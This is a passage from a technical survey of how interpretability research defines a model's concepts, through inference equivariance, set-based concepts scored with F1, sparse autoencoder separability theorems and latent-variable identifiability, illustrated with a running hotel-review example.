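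One example is an unknown function with two yes/no inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and one output, $Y$. The translation reads $X_1$ as "one", $X_2$ as "red" and $Y$ as "even". If every picture shows either a zero or a one, this translation implies that $Y$ is yes exactly when $X_1$ is no, regardless of $X_2$.

| Picture, in the user's terms | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Y = m(X)$ | The user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
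| Red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | Even |
| Zero, not red | 0 | 0 | 1 | Even |
| One, not red | 1 | 0 | 0 | Odd |

In the second row, the model turns (0, 0) into 1, which translates as "even". On the other route, (0, 0) translates as "not a one, not red", and a user who knows that zero is even also answers "even". The two routes agree in the other two rows as well.

However, two yes/no inputs have four combinations, and the table leaves out (1, 1), the red one, which the user would call odd. If the model outputs 0 for this input, the diagram commutes. If it outputs 1, the model has learned a different rule, "not a one, or red", which fits the first three rows equally well. A single input for which the two routes give different results is enough to refute the claim that a particular model is interpretable to a particular user under a particular translation. False claims are therefore much easier to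 refute under this definition than under "understandable to a person".

Interpretability therefore depends on the user. Someone who believes zero is odd would disagree with the model on two of the three rows, so the same model would not be interpretable to that person.

Interpretability also comes in degrees, since the diagram may commute for some inputs and not others. One natural measure is the share of inputs on which the routes agree,

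$$A = \Pr_x\big[\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))\big].$$

For the latent L from the hotel example, a user who expects noise complaints scores 6/8 and one who expects words for sound scores 8/8. But these scores depend on which reviews are in the sample. Without R4 and R5, both users would have perfect scores.

Barbiero and colleagues also conclude that any function is interpretable in principle. If $\tau$ leaves everything unchanged and $h$ is a copy of $m$, the diagram always commutes. They add that not every user will find such a function easy to understand. But if no user is named, "this model is interpretable" is true of every model, so no experiment can refute it. The choice of translation can also make the claim trivially true. If $\tau$ turns every output into "a number", a user who always answers "a number" is always right. Researchers therefore have to fix both the user and the translation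 before they see the results, and the translation has to preserve the differences that matter. Barbiero and colleagues call a translation sound if it preserves concepts, and they define a concept as a set of items paired with the descriptions that are true of every item in the set.

### The cost of checking

To guarantee that the diagram commutes, someone has to check every possible input. With $D$ yes/no inputs there are $2^D$ combinations. A picture of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels has 100 inputs, so its table has

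$$2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

rows. At a billion rows a second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years.

Certainty about a model requires this much testing when one can examine the model only from outside. Accepting slightly less certainty greatly reduces the number of tests. If a user predicts the model correctly on all 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, a researcher can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than 0.1% of inputs from the same source. Looking inside the model can also reduce the testing. If the weights show that the parity model ignores colour, checking two rows is enough.

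Barbiero and colleagues propose to shrink the table by replacing the $D$ inputs with a much smaller number $K$ of concepts, $C_1, \dots, C_K$. This works if, once the concepts are known, no input $X_j$ carries any further information about the output:

$$I(Y; X_j \mid C_1, \dots, C_K) = 0.$$

A table of every combination of ten yes/no concepts needs only 1,024 rows, but it covers only the step from concepts to output. In a concept bottleneck model for knee x-rays, a radiologist could understand exactly how bone spurs affect the predicted severity even if the model detected bone spurs in the wrong x-rays. Someone would have to check the detection step separately, and the input to that step is again pixels.

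Explaining a complicated model with a simpler imitation adds another check, because the imitation's outputs have to match the model's and the user's predictions have to match the imitation's. If each match holds for 90% of inputs, the user may predict the original model correctly on as few as 80%.

### Correct predictions with the wrong meanings

Even a user who predicts every output may misunderstand what the model represents. Barbiero and colleagues give an example in which the meanings of a network's labels for "zero" and "one" are swapped, yet the diagram still commutes. Similarly, suppose a model reads two hotel reviews, each of which either complains about noise or praises the quiet, and reports whether the guests disagree. A user who swaps the meanings of the complaint and praise latents will still predict every answer correctly, because swapping them in both reviews doesn't change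 whether the guests disagree. Testing the outputs therefore couldn't reveal the mistake. Barbiero and colleagues suggest alignment as a remedy, meaning a match between the model's latents and a person's own concepts.

In the follow-up paper *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) call the ability to predict a model's outputs "essential (but not enough)" and add three conditions. The model should keep only the information its task requires, its variables should mean what the user's variables mean, and it should belong to a family of models the user can reason about.

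They illustrate the condition about families with a rule known as exclusive or, which is also the rule for whether two guests disagree. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 for a complaint and 0 for praise. The model's log-odds of answering "disagree" are

$$s(x_1, x_2) = \alpha(x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2) + \beta,$$

which equals $\beta$ when the guests agree and $\alpha + \beta$ when they disagree. A student who can think only in weighted sums, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, cannot reproduce this. For any weighted sum, $s(0,0) + s(1,1)$ equals $s(0,1) + s(1,0)$, but in the model the first total is $2\beta$ and the second is $2\alpha + 2\beta$. A researcher who can also use the term $\max\{0, x_1 + x_2 - 1\}$ can reproduce the model exactly, by giving that term a weight of $-2\alpha$. So the model is interpretable to the researcher and not to the student.

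By this standard, Barbiero and colleagues disqualify sparse autoencoders, along with concept-based models that pass their concepts to an ordinary deep network, because the step from concepts to output has no structure that a user could know in advance. This severe verdict on one of the field's main tools depends on which models a person can reason about, which Barbiero and colleagues take as given. A real student could memorise the four cases. Researchers would need experiments like those of Doshi-Velez and Kim to find out what people can reason about.

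The 2026 paper also answers Murphy. Three of its four conditions mention the user, so the same model can meet a single general definition for one person and not for another. "Within reach" also has a general definition, but whether something is within reach depends on whose arm it is. This is a good reply to the argument from users and tasks, though the 2025 paper described its own definition as "not universal". Neither paper gives a way to call a model interpretable without specifying to whom.

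### Explanations of the mechanism

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, by the explanations researchers seek. These explanations must meet four conditions in addition to making correct predictions.

According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the larger system of prompts and tools around it. It must also be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" fails this condition because there is no aether. The explanation must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes from cause to effect step by step without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" only cites a law, whereas an account of atoms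 vibrating harder and moving further apart describes a mechanism. Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, a condition they explain much less fully.

They then distinguish two ways in which an explanation can fit a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps $s_i$ match the model's activations $x_i$ at each layer $i$. Suppose one network tells ones from zeros by looking for a vertical stroke and another by looking for a closed loop. Their outputs may be identical, in which case inference equivariance does not distinguish them. But "it looks for a vertical stroke" is explanatorily faithful only to the first network. A researcher can refute it for the second by examining or changing the activations, even if all its predictions are correct.

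It is less clear how to refute an explanation that matches only roughly, because there is no fixed threshold for how close the match must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how precise an explanation must be depends on its purpose. Guaranteeing that a critical system is safe requires a closer match than crude steering does.

The ontic condition is even harder to test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that it may be impossible to test directly whether a feature in a network is real, and they borrow an argument from the philosophy of science. They argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and holds up when researchers intervene on them, its success would be a miracle unless it were roughly true. Critics of the original argument reply that successful theories have often included things that do not exist, such as the aether of nineteenth-century optics. Williams, Oldenburg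 and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without treating any one level as the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. On that view, two explanations that divide a network differently need not compete, and evidence for one does not refute the other.

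### Explanatory optimism

An explanation could meet all four conditions and still be impossible for anyone to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore think that mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism.

Some of the concepts that a machine uses but people don't understand may just be unfamiliar, so people could learn them with effort and good explanations. Others might be alien concepts, which matter to the model's behaviour but could never be translated into human terms. The strong version of the conjecture is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence in some "explanatory complexity class". The weak version replaces "everything" with "most". In the terms of Barbiero and colleagues, some function $h$ always matches the model, and the optimist adds that a human being could be that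 $h$.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for the conjecture, and say that researchers should reconsider mechanistic interpretability if even the weak version is false. But the conjecture would be hard to disprove as it stands. The strong version allows people unlimited time, memory aids and other tools, so if they fail to understand a model, a defender can always say they need more time. Nobody has defined the complexity class either, so a defender could place any apparent counterexample outside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask other researchers to supply the missing definitions, including a measure of "most". Until someone does, nobody can tell whether the clusters that annotators of BERT called uninterpretable contain alien concepts or ones that haven't been explained yet.

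## A concept as a set of items

Researchers could avoid arguing about "meaningful" and "interpretable" by defining a concept as its extension, the set of items it applies to. "Noise complaints" would then be just the set {R1, R2, R3, R4}. The reviews that activate latent L form another set, {R1, R2, R3, R5}, and anyone can measure how well L represents the concept by comparing the two sets.

The idea has a long history in philosophy. Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nominalism in Metaphysics* calls strict nominalists, deny that two red apples share a further thing, redness. Some of them try to explain redness using sets of red objects instead. Zhang and colleagues call this the class-nominalist view. They adopt it for sparse autoencoders mainly because they think it fits what interpretability researchers already do, rather than for metaphysical reasons.

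### From examples to labels

The best argument for treating a concept as a set of items is that it fits how researchers already work. They name latents from the items that activate them most strongly, and they usually check the names against more items. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared the methods 19 studies used to check such names. Some studies showed pictures to crowdworkers, some used labelled datasets, and some had a language model predict the activations. Almost every method could be written as a formula with two inputs: how strongly the neuron or latent responds to each item, and whether the proposed concept applies to that item. With such a formula, two researchers who understand "noise complaint" differently but mark the same reviews will get the same score for a given latent.

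The word clusters in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* were an early example of the set-based approach. Annotators examined 279 of the 1,000 clusters and found 243 (87%) meaningful. But many clusters fitted more than one description. The words in one cluster all ended in "est" and were superlative adjectives, and another cluster contained hyphenated words that were also adjectives. The annotators gave such clusters both labels. The 87% therefore measures how often people could find something the words had in common, which may not be the reason BERT placed them close together.

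### Sets with descriptions

Formal concept analysis handles double labels by pairing each set of items with all the properties those items share. Barbiero and colleagues use it in their account of inference equivariance, with sentences in place of properties. A set of sentences and a set of objects form a concept if the objects are exactly those that all the sentences are true of, and the sentences are exactly those that are true of all the objects.

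In the paper's example, the objects are a red 1, a red 0, a red fruit, and a 1 and a 0 that are not red. "Red" is the only sentence on the list that is true of all three red objects, and it is true of no others, so "red" and those three objects form a concept. The red 1 and the red 0 alone do not form a concept, because the only sentence they share is "red", which is also true of the fruit.

The list also includes the sentences "zero" and "even", which are true of the same two objects, so any concept that contains one must contain the other. Barbiero and colleagues overlook this when they give "red" and "zero" as the sentences of a narrower concept. The only red zero is also even, so their definition requires "even" as well.

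Pairing sets with sentences also limits the number of concepts. Eight reviews can form $2^8 = 256$ sets, most of them as arbitrary as {R2, R5, R8}. Philosophers who identify properties with sets have the same problem on a much larger scale, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one common reply, that some sets are more natural than others. Formal concept analysis doesn't need a notion of naturalness, because it admits only the sets that sentences on the list can pick out, but somebody has to choose the list.

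Zhang and colleagues take the list from the model, using its latents in place of sentences. Given a set of items $C$, they find every latent that is active on all of $C$, and then every item that activates all of those latents. The result is the smallest set containing $C$ that the available latents can define. If L is the only latent, the procedure adds R5 when it starts from {R1, R2, R3}. When it starts from the four noise complaints, it returns all eight reviews, because L is inactive on R4 and so no latent is active on all four. A single missed item is enough to make the procedure useless for that concept, so Zhang and colleagues relax it when they study a language model.

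### Scoring L

Real latents rarely match a concept exactly, so researchers need a score. Let $N$ be the set of items that activate a latent. Precision is the share of $N$ that belongs to $C$, and recall is the share of $C$ that belongs to $N$. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the two names the other way round.) The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|C \cap N|}{|C| + |N|} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of misplaced items}}{|C| + |N|}.$$

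An item is misplaced if it belongs to one set but not the other. For L and "noise complaints", the misplaced items are R4, which L misses, and R5, which L wrongly includes. Precision and recall are both 3/4, and F1 is $1 - 2/8 = 0.75$.

| Label | Reviews it applies to | Precision | Recall | F1 | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise complaint | R1, R2, R3, R4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 2 of 8 |
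| Is about noise | R1 to R5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.89 | 1 of 8 |
| Uses a word for sound | R1, R2, R3, R5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 8 |
| Is a hotel review | R1 to R8 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 4 of 8 |

The label in the last row, "is a hotel review", applies to everything and still gets an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.75 means little here. Precision alone is not enough either, because this label has perfect precision simply because every review that activates L is a hotel review.

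Oikarinen and colleagues make the same point with a neuron that responds to pets. If a researcher shows people only the pictures that activate it, they will agree that "animal" describes every one, even though that label is too broad. This is perhaps the most common way to check a label, and it measures only precision. Recall alone would give a perfect score to "dog", which is too narrow. To find better measures, they took correct labels and either deleted half of the marks showing which items fit the label, chosen at random, or added extra ones. A good measure should give the damaged labels a lower score. Only five of the 18 measures they tried passed both tests, including F1.

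### Which sets latents can mark out

Once concepts are sets, it becomes possible to prove which ones a sparse autoencoder can represent. Zhang and colleagues allow several latents to represent a concept jointly, and count a group of latents as active on an item only if every latent in the group is active. Let $\theta$ be the region of the representation space where the group is active, and $X$ the region that the data occupy. They define three increasingly strict standards:

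- **Detection:** the group is active on every item in $C$, so $C \subseteq \theta$. It may be active on other items too.
- **Separation:** among the data, the group is active on the items in $C$ and no others, so $\theta \cap X = C$.
- **Approximation:** $\theta$ matches $C$ across the whole space, including places where there are no data. The points that belong to only one of the two may have a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$, where the researcher decides how much weight each part of the space gets.

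Detection is easier than separation, since a latent that is active on everything detects every concept. Suppose the representation is a single number and there are three items, at 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU latent is active where $wx + b > 0$, so on a line it is active everywhere to one side of some point. A latent active above 2.5 separates {3}, but no single latent can separate {2}, because any latent active at 2 is also active at 1 or 3. Two latents can separate {2} if one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5.

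ReLU latents acting jointly cannot separate {1, 3} from 2, however many there are. Each latent would have to be active at both 1 and 3, so $w + b > 0$ and $3w + b > 0$. Averaging the two inequalities gives $2w + b > 0$, so the latent is also active at 2.

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. The convex hull of a set, $\mathrm{Conv}(C)$, contains the points of $C$ and everything between them. Let $D$ be the items outside $C$. For a finite collection of items, Zhang and colleagues prove that one ReLU latent can separate $C$ if and only if

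$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \mathrm{Conv}(D) = \varnothing,$$

and that some group of latents can separate it if and only if

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap D = \varnothing.$$

For {2}, the hull of the other items runs from 1 to 3 and includes 2, so one latent fails. A group succeeds because 2 is not one of the other items. For {1, 3}, the hull includes the item at 2, so a group fails as well.

The second theorem covers only groups in which every latent must be active, so it limits the model less than it may seem to. A later layer could easily pick out {1, 3} by responding when either of two latents is active, one below 1.5 and the other above 2.5. A Top-K autoencoder, which keeps only the $k$ highest scores for each item, can do it with one latent. In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, $k = 2$ and three latents have scores of $1$, $2x - 2$ and $6 - 2x$. At 1 and 3, the first latent has the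 second-highest score, so it is active. At 2, the other two both score 2, so the first is inactive. The first latent is therefore active on exactly {1, 3}, but this depends on the scores of the other two.

Approximation matters when new items may appear in unfamiliar places. For example, the latent that separates {3} by being active above 2.5 would also be active on an item at 400. Zhang and colleagues prove that groups of ReLU latents can approximate a concept arbitrarily closely only if it is convex, apart from differences to which the researcher gives no weight. Each latent supplies one flat boundary, so a group approximates a rounded region as a many-sided polygon approximates a circle. With $m$ latents in $r$ dimensions, the extra error from using flat boundaries is at most proportional to $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. Halving this bound takes twice as many latents in three dimensions and 256 times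 as many in 17.

All of these results are about what suitable weights could achieve. Whether training finds such weights is an empirical question.

### Photographs, reviews and first letters

Zhang and colleagues trained many sparse autoencoders on representations of Imagenette photographs, which fall into ten easily distinguished classes, and of sentences from Yelp reviews. For each class or star rating, they ranked the latents by F1, combined the best ones into groups of increasing size, and measured how well each group matched the label on test data.

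Groups often did better than single latents. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, the best single ReLU latent in one autoencoder had an F1 of 0.446, and a group of five had 0.768. For sentences from one-star reviews, a group of three raised F1 only from 0.541 to 0.590. Larger groups are not always better, because each new latent may exclude some of the right items along with the wrong ones. The advantage of groups also depends on the type of autoencoder. With ReLU autoencoders alone, a group gave the best score for 13 of the 15 concepts. When Zhang and colleagues included Top-K autoencoders, a single Top-K latent gave the best score for 12 of the 15.

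The Yelp scores also depend heavily on how the set was drawn up. Each sentence received the star rating of the review it came from, so "We parked round the back" belongs to the one-star set if it appeared in a one-star review. A latent that responded perfectly to angry sentences would score badly against that set because the labels are unreliable for individual sentences.

This explanation does not apply to the photographs, whose classes are clear. On Imagenette, a linear classifier reached an F1 of about 0.998 on its own training data, while the best groups of latents reached 0.897 with Top-K and 0.752 with ReLU. The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from the labels, but it suggests that the original representations separate the classes much better than the autoencoders' latents do. A poor or missing match among the latents is therefore weak evidence that the model itself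 lacks a concept.

A good match can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues retrained the autoencoders without any photographs of tench, then looked for groups of latents that identified tench. The best Top-K group had an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single latent when training had included tench. The best ReLU group had a precision of 0.94 but a recall of 0.61. So latents that had developed for other classes could together identify most of a class that was absent from training. However, tench was the easiest class to separate, and the results might be worse for other classes.

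Zhang and colleagues took 168,964 tokens (words and pieces of words) from the vocabulary of the language model Gemma-2-2B and treated each first letter as a concept. Nobody disputes which tokens belong to a concept like "begins with s", and a computer can list them all. In each of 36 autoencoders, they found the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of a letter's tokens. That latent matched the letter in only 5% of cases, even though a match required only 70% of the tokens activating it to begin with the letter. The latent for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Most of these latents seemed to respond to something like "the letter is near the start".

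Even that description fitted poorly, though the usual test did not show this. A language model wrote a rule for the "b" latent from samples of tokens. The rule had an F1 of 0.93 on held-out tokens but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The test sample contained fixed numbers of tokens of each kind, whereas tokens that do not activate the latent are far more common in the vocabulary.

A rule's F1 score can depend heavily on the proportion of active tokens in the test sample. Suppose a latent is active on 50 tokens in every 1,000, and a rule accepts 90% of the active tokens and 10% of the inactive ones. In a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the rule's F1 is 0.9. In the full 1,000, it accepts 45 active tokens and 95 inactive ones, and its F1 falls to 0.47. A study that defines concepts as sets therefore has to say which population the sets come from, and test on a sample with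 the same proportions as that population.

### Properties that coincide

Suppose the researcher learns which room each guest had. The guests who wrote R1, R2, R3 and R5 had rooms facing the street, and the others did not. (R5 praises the double glazing.) "The guest's room faces the street" applies to the same four reviews as "uses a word for sound", so it also has an F1 of 1 against L. No score that depends only on the sets can favour one label over the other. If a concept is a set, the two labels name the same concept. Yet they are different claims about L, and a hotel manager who relied on the wrong one might replace windows unnecessarily.

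In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) objects that the main methods for finding concepts in image models rely on a few examples, which fit many meanings. Researchers never have a concept's full extension, which for "dog" would include every dog there will ever be. One study reported that a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars had learned the concept "airplane", because a neuron responded to the parts of pictures that showed airplanes. But those parts also show a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the network may detect only that. Räz connects this problem with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that pointing at something does not settle what a word refers to.

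Choosing the label from a fixed list makes matters worse, because even the best label on the list may be wrong. Concept activation vectors avoid the fixed list by letting users supply their own examples, as many and as varied as they like. Räz accepts that this helps, but points out that users still control only the examples, not how the network represents them.

Defenders of the set view can reply that there were too few examples. If "street" and "sound" are different concepts, they must differ on some review, and the researcher should find it. Suppose R9 comes from a guest with a street-facing room who writes only about breakfast, and L is inactive on it. R9 is then misplaced under "street" but not under "sound". If no such review exists, the researcher can write one or alter an old one.

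Research on BERT shows that new items can change a label completely. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221. Those from Quora questions were about the meanings of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels showed characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections of text, the neurons examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

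Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions in BERT's representation space, though there was no reason to expect these to represent anything. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences chosen at random. One reason is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to have something in common. This result counts against the everyday practice that makes the set view attractive, but less against the view itself, because ten top sentences from one source are a tiny and unusual part of an extension. The label "is about songs" would have failed if a researcher had scored it against everything that activates neuron 221 in all four collections.

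More items help only if the candidate concepts classify them differently. A thousand further reviews from the same hotel will not distinguish "street" from "sound" if every guest on the street side mentions the traffic. Similarly, only a review that mentions a helicopter without using a word for sound can distinguish "uses a word for sound" from "uses a word for sound or mentions a helicopter".

Knowledge of how the model works, which the set of reviews doesn't provide, makes some rival labels easier to dismiss. L depends only on a review's text, so identical reviews would produce identical activations whichever way the guests' rooms faced. L can therefore respond to the street only through words that tend to go with it, which is a strong argument against the "street" label.

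Other pairs of properties apply to exactly the same possible items. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, so no drawing could show whether a latent for triangles responds to the sides or the angles. A network could count either one, but the set view has no way to express the question of which it counts.

Räz suggests two partial remedies. Researchers can look for the same concept using several methods with different weaknesses, and trust a finding more if the methods agree. They can also generate artificial datasets with labels for intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures in pictures of animals. This gives them much better control over which features occur together, because they can vary the paws without changing the fur, but they have to decide what counts as a paw before they can generate a set of examples.

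People also rely on the property whenever they extend a set to a new item. Suppose a tenth review reads, "You can set your watch by the trams, starting at five." Someone has to decide whether it is a noise complaint before L can be scored on it, and they can't tell from the set {R1, R2, R3, R4}. They decide by asking whether the guest is complaining about noise, which is a question about the property.

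## A concept as a hidden cause of the data

Some researchers define a concept as one of the hidden variables that produced the items in a dataset. Noise is such a variable for review R4. A wedding party kept the guest who wrote it awake, and the noise shaped the review even though the guest never used a word for sound.

This view applies the realist reading of latent variables, which Borsboom and colleagues defended for questionnaires, to texts and images. It is stricter than the working definition, under which a property need not cause anything. A study can therefore be wrong about more. If noise and price produced the reviews, a method that returns a blend of the two is mistaken, no matter how well the blend sorts the reviews.

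Researchers usually write the idea as

$$x = g(z), \qquad z = (z_1, \dots, z_d),$$

where $x$ is the item, $z$ lists the hidden variables and $g$ is the process that turns them into an item. For a photograph, $z$ might include an object's shape, its colour and the position of the lamp, and $g$ would be the optics of the scene. For a review, $z$ might include how noisy the room was and what it cost, and $g$ would be the guest's writing. The researcher has many examples of $x$ and wants to work back to $z$, usually without knowing $g$.

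### Two definitions

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, define a concept as a discrete latent variable $z_i$, each of whose values is a distinct attribute that people can interpret. Tense is a concept, for example, with values such as past and present. The variables may depend on one another in any way, and together they generate both a passage $x$ and the token $y$ that comes next:

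$$p(x, y) = \sum_z p(z)\,p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z).$$

From this model Liu and colleagues derive what a language model's representations should contain. Under certain conditions, the representation of a passage is approximately

$$h \approx A\,\ell(x) + b,$$

where $\ell(x)$ lists the log-probability $\log p(z_i \mid x)$ of every value of every concept, and the matrix $A$ mixes these numbers together. One of the conditions is that the passage leaves almost no doubt about the value of any concept. That is plausible for tense, but not for whether a reviewer ever stayed at the hotel. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that many different ways of undoing the mixture fit equally well, so they add the assumption that only a few concepts are active in any passage.

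Their definition combines two requirements that can come apart, because the variables that generated a text need not be ones that people can name.

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, are more cautious. They write $X = f(Z)$ but do not claim that $Z$ is the mechanism that really produced the data. For them, a concept is a linear map $A$, and an item satisfies the concept with value $b$ if $AZ = b$. For a concept with a single value, such as redness, $A$ is one row of numbers $a$, and the items with redness $b$ are those for which $a \cdot Z = b$. If $Z$ has three dimensions, these items lie on a plane, and a different value of $b$ gives a parallel plane. "Small and dark red" needs two rows, one for redness and one for size, and its items lie on a line. Such planes and lines are called affine subspaces.

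If $Z$ need not be real, a study cannot be wrong for missing the true causes. It can still fail a weaker test: everyone who fits the same data should arrive at the same concepts. Researchers call a quantity identifiable if the evidence determines it up to stated harmless differences, such as the order and scale of the variables. Realists need identifiability too, because nobody can observe $z$ directly, so researchers have only the data to choose between rival accounts of it.

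### Noise and price

Suppose that hotels vary in noise, $z_1$, and price, $z_2$, and that after rescaling these are independent standard Gaussians, meaning that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both have mean 0 and variance $(1+1)/2 = 1$. Their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$, and for variables built in this way from Gaussians, zero covariance implies independence. So $u$ and $v$ are independent standard Gaussians as well. Since $z_1 = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $z_2 = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$, the same reviews also come from

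$$x = g\!\left(\frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}, \frac{u-v}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \tilde{g}(u, v).$$

The two models give every possible review the same probability, so collecting more reviews would not help to choose between them. A researcher who fitted the second model might find good names for its variables. Hotels with a high $u$ are noisy and expensive, so $u$ could be "city centre", while hotels with a high $v$ are noisy and cheap, so $v$ could be "you get what you pay for". The sum and the difference are just one alternative, since rotating $z_1$ and $z_2$ through any other angle gives another pair that fits equally well.

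Statisticians have long known about this problem in factor analysis. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that it disappears for linear models if the hidden variables are not Gaussian. Suppose instead that noise and price are each either $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally likely. If $u = \sqrt{2}$, noise and price must both be $+1$, so $v$ must be 0. Knowing $u$ now gives information about $v$, so a researcher who insists on independent variables can reject the pair. Independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals, relies on this.

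### What the general result rules out

This fix fails if $g$ can be any smooth function. One can stretch each variable until it follows a bell curve, then rotate the variables, and let a new $g$ undo both steps. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that without limits on $g$ there are always infinitely many solutions.

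If independence is the only requirement for hidden causes, some absurd candidates qualify. For example, the length of a review could be one of its hidden causes. Suppose we measure each review's length and the time the guest spent writing it, then replace the time with its percentile among reviews of the same length. The percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 at every length, so the percentile is independent of length. We can still recover the original time from the length and the percentile. The same method works for any two measurements of a review.

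*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for representation learning. For any two or more independent hidden variables $z$ with a smooth distribution, there is another set $f(z)$ that fits the data equally well, and changing any one variable in $z$ changes every variable in $f(z)$. In the hotel example, raising noise by 1 while keeping the price fixed raises both $u$ and $v$ by about 0.71. A method that separates the variables in one model therefore mixes those in the other, and no one can tell from the items alone which model produced them. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models. Without labels, it seemed impossible to identify which ones had separated the variables well. According to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*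 (2020), a longer version of the paper, the proof covers only independent variables, though a similar result probably holds for dependent ones.

The theorem is about all possible generating processes at once. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real processes may have structure that the theorem ignores, and that training might happen to favour $z$ over $f(z)$. A representation built from $u$ and $v$ also retains noise, which a linear probe trained with labels can recover as $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$. The result is a much bigger problem for methods that look for concepts without labels, such as sparse autoencoders, than for probes or concept bottleneck models.

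### Assumptions that choose between the models

Every way out of the problem adds an assumption that $z$ satisfies and its rivals do not.

Suppose a hotel chain soundproofs half of its hotels, chosen at random. In the first model, this changes noise but not price. In the second, it changes $u$ and $v$ by the same amount. A researcher who assumes that each intervention affects only one hidden variable can therefore reject the second model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, report that proofs of identifiability typically need data from several interventions on the hidden variables. Such interventions are easy in a simulator, where a programmer can move the lamp and nothing else. With hotels, the assumption fails if soundproofed rooms cost more, and with most text nobody can intervene on the writer.

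Rajendran and colleagues use selection instead. Starting from a base collection, they filter it for items that roughly satisfy a concept, which changes the distribution of the hidden variables from $p(z)$ to

$$p_C(z) \propto p(z)\,q(b - a \cdot z),$$

where $q$ describes the errors in the filtering. Picking out reviews of noisy hotels in this way shifts the average noise but not the average price, if the two are independent, whereas both $u$ and $v$ shift. Rajendran and colleagues prove that $n$ one-dimensional concepts need only $n + 2$ such environments, as they call the different collections, under assumptions they consider mild. Most earlier guarantees needed at least as many environments as $Z$ has dimensions, which could be thousands. The researcher then knows each concept's values up to a shift and a change of scale. The scale can be negative, so the result does not distinguish "noisy"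 from "quiet". This makes few demands on $p(z)$, but somebody has to be able to recognise a review of a noisy hotel before the filtering starts, and the guarantee does not extend to concepts that nobody filtered for.

A third approach uses pairs of items that differ in only a few concepts, and nobody needs to know which ones. Joshi and colleagues describe the sparse shift autoencoder, which looks for variables that explain the difference within each pair with as few changes as possible. In the hotel example, the pairs might be reviews of the same hotel in different years.

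| What changed | Change in (noise, price) | Change in ($u$, $v$) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Price only | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Noise and price equally | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

With pairs like those in the first two rows, noise and price give the sparser description. If every pair is like the one in the last row, $u$ alone is sparser, and the method returns "city centre". Joshi and colleagues likewise point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method cannot recover either one separately.

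Sparsity can also apply to single items. If most reviews are about either noise or price but not both, most points lie along the two axes, and after a rotation each of those points needs two non-zero numbers instead of one. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that if hidden variables are sparse and the network has enough neurons, the best encoders give each neuron a single meaning. The proof also assumes that the neurons' activity is non-negative and their energy is limited. Sparse autoencoders depend on the same idea.

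### Variables that any model must contain

Two agents, Alice and Bob, may make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different hidden variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is. If she can, Bob has the information he needs to understand her.

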